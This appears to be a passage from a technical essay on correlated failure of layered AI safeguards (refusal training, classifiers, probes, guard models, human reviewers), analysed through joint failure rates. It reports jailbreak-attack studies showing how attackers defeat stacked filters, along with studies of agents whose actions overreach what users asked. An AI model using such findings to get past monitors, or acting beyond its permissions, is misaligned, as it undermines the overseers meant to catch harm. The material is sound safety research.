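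Three of the methods fit easily into current training: feedback from people, feedback from AI systems, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one. According to Dung and Mai, human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. The other two methods are vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems. Adding either to human feedback would therefore cover none of its five weaknesses.

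One more promising combination is debate, which trains AI systems to argue opposing sides before a judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that threatens both is dangerous generalization from training to new situations. They contradict the table in their discussion, where they say that representation engineering avoids this problem.

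These are theoretical judgments, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, and they don't provide a value of φ. Two methods may be unreliable under the same condition but still fail on different requests. The analysis also excludes monitoring, so it does not cover filters around a refusal-trained model.

### Three kinds of joint failure under attack

Under attack, "failing together" can mean different things, because an attacker may write a different prompt for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three quantities:

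- **Shared vulnerability of behaviours:** the share of harmful behaviours that an attacker can obtain despite either safeguard, using a separate prompt for each.
- **Joint failure on the same prompt:** the share of prompts that defeat both safeguards when each receives the same text.
- **Success against the assembled stack:** the share of behaviours that an attacker can obtain when all the safeguards operate together.

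In the φ formula, J stands for joint failure on the same prompt. Applying the formula to shared vulnerability gives the share of behaviours on which both attacks succeed, but this does not determine joint failure on a single prompt.

None of the three measured quantities bounds another. Suppose an attacker can defeat each of two filters on all 100 behaviours, but each filter catches every prompt that defeats the other. Shared vulnerability is then 100%, while joint failure on the same prompt is zero. Now suppose the search for prompts involves chance, and it succeeds against the first filter only on behaviours 1 to 50 and against the second only on behaviours 51 to 100. Shared vulnerability is then zero, but all 100 prompts it found might defeat both filters. An attacker who targets the whole stack may find prompts that both searches missed, or may find none that defeats every layer.

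Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards and 100 harmful behaviours. The safeguards were a likelihood filter, a statistic for unusual text, a separate guard model, two probes, an instruction encouraging refusal, and a method that follows the majority of the model's responses to altered copies of a prompt. They protected Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, two small models from 2023, so the results may not apply to current systems.

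A safeguard counted as defeated only if the protected model also gave a harmful answer. The model's refusals therefore affect every result and make the safeguards look more alike. For example, two filters that never block anything have a φ of 1 because the model alone determines the outcome for both.

### Shared vulnerability and shared prompts

To measure how much agreement the attack itself produces, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack three times on Vicuna without any safeguard. φ between two runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658 and averaged 0.620. With safeguards in place, the fifteen pairs without the guard model had φ between 0.488 and 0.646. Five exceeded 0.620, by at most 0.026, well within the measurement uncertainty. The six pairs with the guard model had φ of at most 0.110, because the guard blocked nearly every attack and left little variation to correlate.

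Much of the agreement arose because some behaviours were easier to obtain than others, as the theory of difficulty functions predicts. Controlling for how often the attack succeeded without safeguards lowered the average φ of the fifteen pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The agreement cannot be attributed to a particular pairing of safeguards on the basis of this experiment, but the results do not show that the safeguards are independent.

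For the test on shared prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts from their attacks. Without a safeguard, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 73.5% of them. The last column gives φ between harmful answers with the safeguard and harmful answers without it.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Prompts blocked | Harmful answers | φ with the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
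| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Unusual-text statistic | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Refusal instruction | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Majority over altered copies | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe also had a φ of 1 with each other, but neither blocked any prompts, so this is not evidence that they share a blind spot. For refusal and the guard model, the table suggests a joint failure rate close to the product of their individual failure rates. Vicuna gave harmful answers to about 11 of the 14 prompts that the guard missed, compared with 10.3 expected if their failures were independent. Fourteen prompts are too few to establish independence, especially since this test used only one run of each attack.

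On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so φ between results with and without the probe was 0.965. The unusual-text statistic, which uses no model, blocked only 295 prompts, but it stopped more that would have succeeded, so its φ was 0.520. This fits the idea that a filter reading activations can duplicate refusal while a separately built one adds protection. However, the same statistic stopped almost nothing on Vicuna, so building a filter separately is not enough to make it useful.

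### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also let the attacker target all the safeguards at once. The full stack on Vicuna failed on 2.3% of attempts and the guard model alone on 3.0%, so the other six safeguards lowered the failure rate by only 0.7 percentage points. Without the guard, those six failed together on 57.3% of attempts, compared with 64.7% for the best of them alone. Multiplying their separate rates would give about 14%, but this would count Vicuna's refusals six times, because each rate already reflects them.

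When the attacker targeted the six safeguards separately, all six failed on only 47.3% of behaviours, ten percentage points below the result for the assembled stack. For four pairs of safeguards, the gap was 7 to 9 points. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the search could explain much of them. Even with no safeguard present, an attack that succeeds on 74% of behaviours, with a φ of 0.62 between runs, would succeed twice on only 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67% of them, a gap of 7 points.

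Wrongful refusals give clearer evidence of interactions. When tested separately, the seven safeguards wrongly refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

### Which assumptions survive an attacker?

The Fréchet upper bound holds if a and b are the success rates of the best possible attacks on each layer and the layers do not affect each other. Any prompt that defeats the whole stack must then defeat each layer, so an attacker cannot succeed against the stack more often than against its strongest layer. Tests with limited attackers do not guarantee this bound. On Vicuna, the middle-layer probe and the refusal instruction together failed on 75.7% of attempts, compared with 73.0% for the better of the two when attacked alone. That difference could be chance, but a stronger attack could produce a much larger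 difference. A second automated attack defeated the guard model on 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first attack, using about a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget.

The lower bounds do not hold when a and b come from separate attacks. Each layer can fail on every behaviour under its own attack even if no single prompt defeats both. The independence product is then neither a lower nor an upper bound on success against the stack. For ordinary harmful requests, Karne's results support positive dependence between refusal and filters, but an attacker can change the sign of the dependence by changing the requests. Assuming independence or negative dependence is more dangerous than assuming positive dependence, because a capable attacker will look for prompts that defeat both layers.

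φ from a fixed test set does not survive either. Even if φ stays the same, attackers can raise J by raising the separate failure rates. Between direct and indirect wording, φ for refusal and WildGuard barely changed, but J rose from 2.9% to 28%. φ can also change. For the same fifteen pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, it was between 0.488 and 0.646 under the first attack and between 0.033 and 0.326 under the second. If an attacker finds prompts that always defeat both layers, φ is undefined because neither layer's results vary.

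A developer can get more relevant evidence by attacking the assembled system, because doing so measures joint failure without assuming φ. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability in the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The exact intervals for independent draws don't apply to that count, because attackers learn from their failures and can reuse a successful method. The result also covers only the attackers who took part and the versions of the model and filters they tested.

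## Does human review fail independently of the machines?

Human reviewers work differently from classifiers and language models, so developers may hope that reviewers make different mistakes. The chance of joint failure depends on how often a reviewer misses harmful requests that the earlier safeguards missed.

In the running example, the reviewer misses 20% of all harmful requests. Suppose the reviewer misses 60% of those that get past the classifier. J for the classifier and the reviewer is then 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, three times the independence product of 0.004. The failure correlation φ is only 0.14, and the reviewer misses 19% of the requests that the classifier catches. Those requests make up 98% of all harmful requests, so an ordinary test of the reviewer would show almost nothing unusual.

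Four features of human review affect the dependence:

| Feature | Expected effect on dependence |
|---|---|
| The same requests are hard for people and machines | Positive |
| The reviewer sees the machine's verdict and defers to it | Positive |
| The machine decides which requests the reviewer sees | Positive if nobody reviews what it passes |
| People and machines have different weaknesses | Weaker, or negative |

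### People and machines judging separately

When reviewers don't see the machine's verdict, the link between their errors and the machine's depends only on shared difficulty and different weaknesses. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) compared people and image classifiers on the same 4,800 images. They estimated how strongly the underlying scores that determine each judge's answer and confidence were correlated between judges. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

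People and machines therefore shared fewer difficulties than judges of the same kind did, but their judgments were still positively correlated. Even a score correlation of 0.4 can mean a lot of joint failure. Under a Gaussian copula with that correlation, the reviewer in the running example would miss about 55% of what gets past the classifier. With a correlation of 0.7, the reviewer would miss 87%.

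Fact-checking is closer to the review of model outputs. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI had low confidence in its verdict on 280 of them. The majority vote of unassisted people was wrong on 29% of those, compared with about 18% of the rest, so sentences that were hard for the AI were also harder for people.

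Some dependence remained within the 280 sentences. Individual raters were wrong on 38.5% of the sentences that the AI got wrong and 28.7% of those it got right, which gives a φ of about 0.10. These errors include both rejecting accurate sentences and accepting inaccurate ones. The φ for all 1,918 sentences could be higher, because selecting only low-confidence sentences removes much of the variation in difficulty.

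Developers can try to train a model to do well where its reviewers tend to fail. In one task in *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), more than 68% of human errors fell within a group containing 10% of cases. Training the model to work with people reduced its error rate in that group from 29% to zero, but it made more errors where people were almost perfect. Such training can make dependence negative, as with the opposite difficulty functions described earlier, but only if the developer knows where reviewers fail and those weaknesses stay the same.

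Medical data suggest that people and machines don't always have such clearly opposite weaknesses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* compared 210 breast cancers missed by AI with 154 missed by people. Masses made up about 41% of each group. Calcifications (small mineral deposits) made up 18% of the cancers missed by AI and 27% of those missed by people.

### Evidence from forecasting

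Forecasting studies can compare human and model errors on questions with known outcomes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found a correlation of 0.216 between human and language-model errors in predicting the results of 43 social-science experiments, and 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The ForecastBench correlation should be read with caution because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 from answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian changed the correlation for the social-science experiments to −0.338, but no other prompt in the study made either correlation negative.

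In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three language models from different companies on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters.

Spiro also compared the models' average bias on each of five topics with that of the Metaculus crowd. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the correlation across topics was 0.87, which Spiro interprets as a sign that models learned existing human biases. But this correlation is based on only five points, and it falls to 0.55 without the technology questions. For questions resolved after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, and the change was not statistically significant.

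To test whether people were picking up the models' errors, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those the models would give, but they also moved towards the true outcomes. After controlling for the movement towards the true outcomes, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it cannot rule out such an influence.

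Forecasting is only a partial guide to review. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would give them both the same error. A reviewer who reads a harmful request doesn't have to predict a future event. The Metaculus forecasts also combine the views of at least 20 people, many of them experienced forecasters, whereas a request may have only one reviewer. These studies make shared human and model biases plausible, but they don't provide a φ to use for review.

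### When the reviewer sees the verdict

A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict may adopt its mistakes, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

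Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. On the 40 later mammograms, these rates would correspond to a φ of about 0.56 for inexperienced readers and 0.37 for very experienced ones. The rates compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of each gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions.

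In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. This shows that false alarms can change readers' judgments. A test of joint misses would need scans in which the AI left a real aneurysm unmarked.

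Jain and colleagues tested several ways of showing an AI's work to fact-checkers. When raters saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters on sentences that the AI had judged wrongly. Showing only the search results and selected quotations avoided this. Raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% of unassisted raters.

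Showing only the evidence would raise φ from about 0.10 to 0.17, but the share of sentences that both the person and the AI get wrong would fall slightly, from 15.2% to 14.2%. φ rises because people improve most on the sentences that the AI gets right. A developer choosing how to display evidence should therefore compare joint failure rates, since a display with a higher φ can still be safer.

Breast screening provides an example with real misses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists assessed mammograms from 220 women after seeing the marks of a first reader, which was an AI system about half the time and a radiologist otherwise. The second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed (62%), but 13 of the 316 the first reader had found (4%). The joint miss rate was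 8.7%, compared with 1.7% if the misses had been independent, and the correlation between the misses (φ) was about 0.61.

The 62% is close to the invented 60% in the running example, but the study cannot show how much of it came from deference, because every second reader saw marks and some of the cancers may have been hard for everyone. Several readings were of the same cancers, so the estimate is less certain than the counts suggest. Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. But most corrections removed false alarms, and only 20 of 213 found a missed cancer.

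Reviewers may also give too much weight to agreement with a machine. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats their own judgment and the machine's as independent, although both rely partly on the same evidence. That person counts the shared evidence twice and becomes too confident when the two agree.

### Reviewing an agent's actions

It is unclear how well these results apply to AI agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions also apply to reviewing autonomous actions. An agent's harmful action may look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did several steps earlier.

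In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or rejected an agent's proposed actions without seeing a machine's verdict. They approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when given a plain description of the next action, and 24.2% when the interface linked each action to relevant earlier steps and stated the combined effect. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than most reviewers would see in practice.

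That interface can create dependence even without showing a verdict, because a monitor has to find the relevant steps. The volunteers always saw correct information, but in a separate test the monitor detected 89.2% of violations. If reviewers did no better on the monitor's misses than people with the plain description, the monitor and reviewer would both fail on about 0.108 × 0.55 = 6% of violations. That is twice the rate expected if their failures were independent, even though the reviewer would not know the monitor's verdict.

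Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people supervising a simulated agent, some of whose actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action allowed 40.3% of the overreaching ones. In another group, where a model reviewed actions first, participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions they saw. The difference isn't clear evidence that people deferred to the model, because the comparison was exploratory and the model's review may have changed which actions they saw.

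Better displays may also make reviewers overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### When the machine chooses what people see

Many systems send only flagged requests to a reviewer. Even a perfect reviewer cannot stop the classifier's misses in these systems, because the reviewer never sees them. J is therefore 0.02 in the running example, which is the upper Fréchet bound.

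Such a reviewer can also make the system worse. If reviewers can release flagged requests, a mistake by either layer is enough to cause harm. With a 19% miss rate on requests that the classifier catches, the reviewer would release 188 of every 1,000 harmful requests. Together with the classifier's 20 misses, 208 would get through, about ten times as many as with the classifier alone.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of such a veto in a study of 45,602 women. Pairs of specialists settled disagreements between a human reader and an AI system. They overruled the AI on 93 cancers it had correctly flagged, although it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known.

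Sending only low-confidence cases to people helps only with low-confidence errors. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 low-confidence sentences sent to people. When people received the AI's evidence for those sentences, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 91.3%. About three quarters of the remaining errors were confident errors that no person reviewed.

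Filtering can also change how reviewers judge the cases they receive. If one request in 100 is harmful and the classifier stops 98% of these, only about one in 5,000 of the remaining requests is harmful. Reviewers who rarely see a harmful request may become less suspicious. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* similarly raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change their threshold when AI that sorts mammograms by risk gives them a reading list with more cancers than usual.

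### Joint failures recorded as harmless

Measuring joint failure requires knowing which requests are harmful. If human reviewers label the requests, any harmful request that both they and the classifier miss is recorded as harmless. The table shows the true results in the running example, where the reviewer misses 60% of the harmful requests that get past the classifier.

| Per 1,000 harmful requests | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses |
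|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches | 792 | 188 |
| Classifier misses | 8 | 12 |

Suppose a developer labels a request harmful only if the classifier or the reviewer catches it. The 12 joint failures then go uncounted, so J appears to be zero. The classifier seems to miss 0.8% of harmful requests instead of 2%, and the dependence appears to be negative. A larger sample would not correct these errors, because its joint failures would also go uncounted.

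The developer could estimate the missing number from the other three, as ecologists estimate a population from two rounds of trapping, but this method assumes the independence that the developer wants to test. It would give 188 × 8/792 = 1.9, less than a sixth of the true figure.

Warren and colleagues show how much the choice of labels can affect measured detection rates. Two human readers together appeared to catch 100% of the cancers found at screening, because a cancer counted as found at screening only if a reader had flagged it. When the researchers included cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, the figure fell to 55.7%. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at the original screening, so the lower figure may overstate how many the readers missed.

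The added cancers also changed which pair looked better. Among cancers found at screening, the two people missed none and the person with AI missed 0.9%. Among all 723 cancers, both people missed 44.3%, while the person and the AI both missed 34.6%. People and machines may have different weaknesses, but the pair with AI also flagged more healthy women, so a lower threshold for flagging could explain some of its advantage.

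Labels become even less reliable when annotators see a model's suggestion, a practice examined in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). If annotators wrongly accept a suggestion, later tests count the model's mistake as a correct answer. Developers can avoid these problems by planting requests they know are harmful, as Hossain and colleagues did, but such tests cover only harms that someone thought of. Following cases until harm appears can reveal other harms, though many misuses of AI may never be discovered.

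### Which assumptions fit each kind of review?

For blind review of ordinary requests, it is reasonable to assume positive dependence by default, though probably weaker dependence than between two language-model judges. The evidence does not justify assuming independence. Even a φ of 0.10, as in the fact-checking data, would raise J to 0.0096 in the running example, so the reviewer would miss 48% of the requests that got past the classifier. To show that the reviewer misses no more than 30% of them, the developer would need to show that φ is at most 0.036. Assuming negative dependence would require evidence from the particular reviewers and classifier.

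Positive quadrant dependence (PQD) is plausible for blind review if the same requests are harder for both humans and machines, but these studies do not test it across pairs of thresholds. They also give no reason to prefer one copula family for harmful requests. Steyvers and colleagues used a convenient Gaussian model for images but did not test it on the rare failures that determine J here.

If the reviewer sees the classifier's verdict, developers should expect stronger positive dependence between the two safeguards' failures and should not use a miss rate measured in blind review. The classifier's failure rate is still an upper bound on J, as long as the reviewer cannot release what the classifier blocks. A single copula may not describe this arrangement, because changing the classifier's threshold changes the verdicts the reviewer sees and so may change the reviewer's judgments.

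A developer can measure the reviewer's miss rate on harmful requests that the classifier missed by mixing known examples of those requests into the reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer missed 30 out of 50, the exact 95% interval for that rate would run from 45% to 74%. With the classifier's miss rate, a, at exactly 0.02, the joint failure rate, J, would lie between 0.009 and 0.015. Finding 50 such requests would take about 2,500 harmful inputs, because the classifier misses one in 50. The developer could also measure how much of the joint failure comes from deference by showing the reviewer the classifier's verdict for a random half of a larger set and hiding it for the rest.
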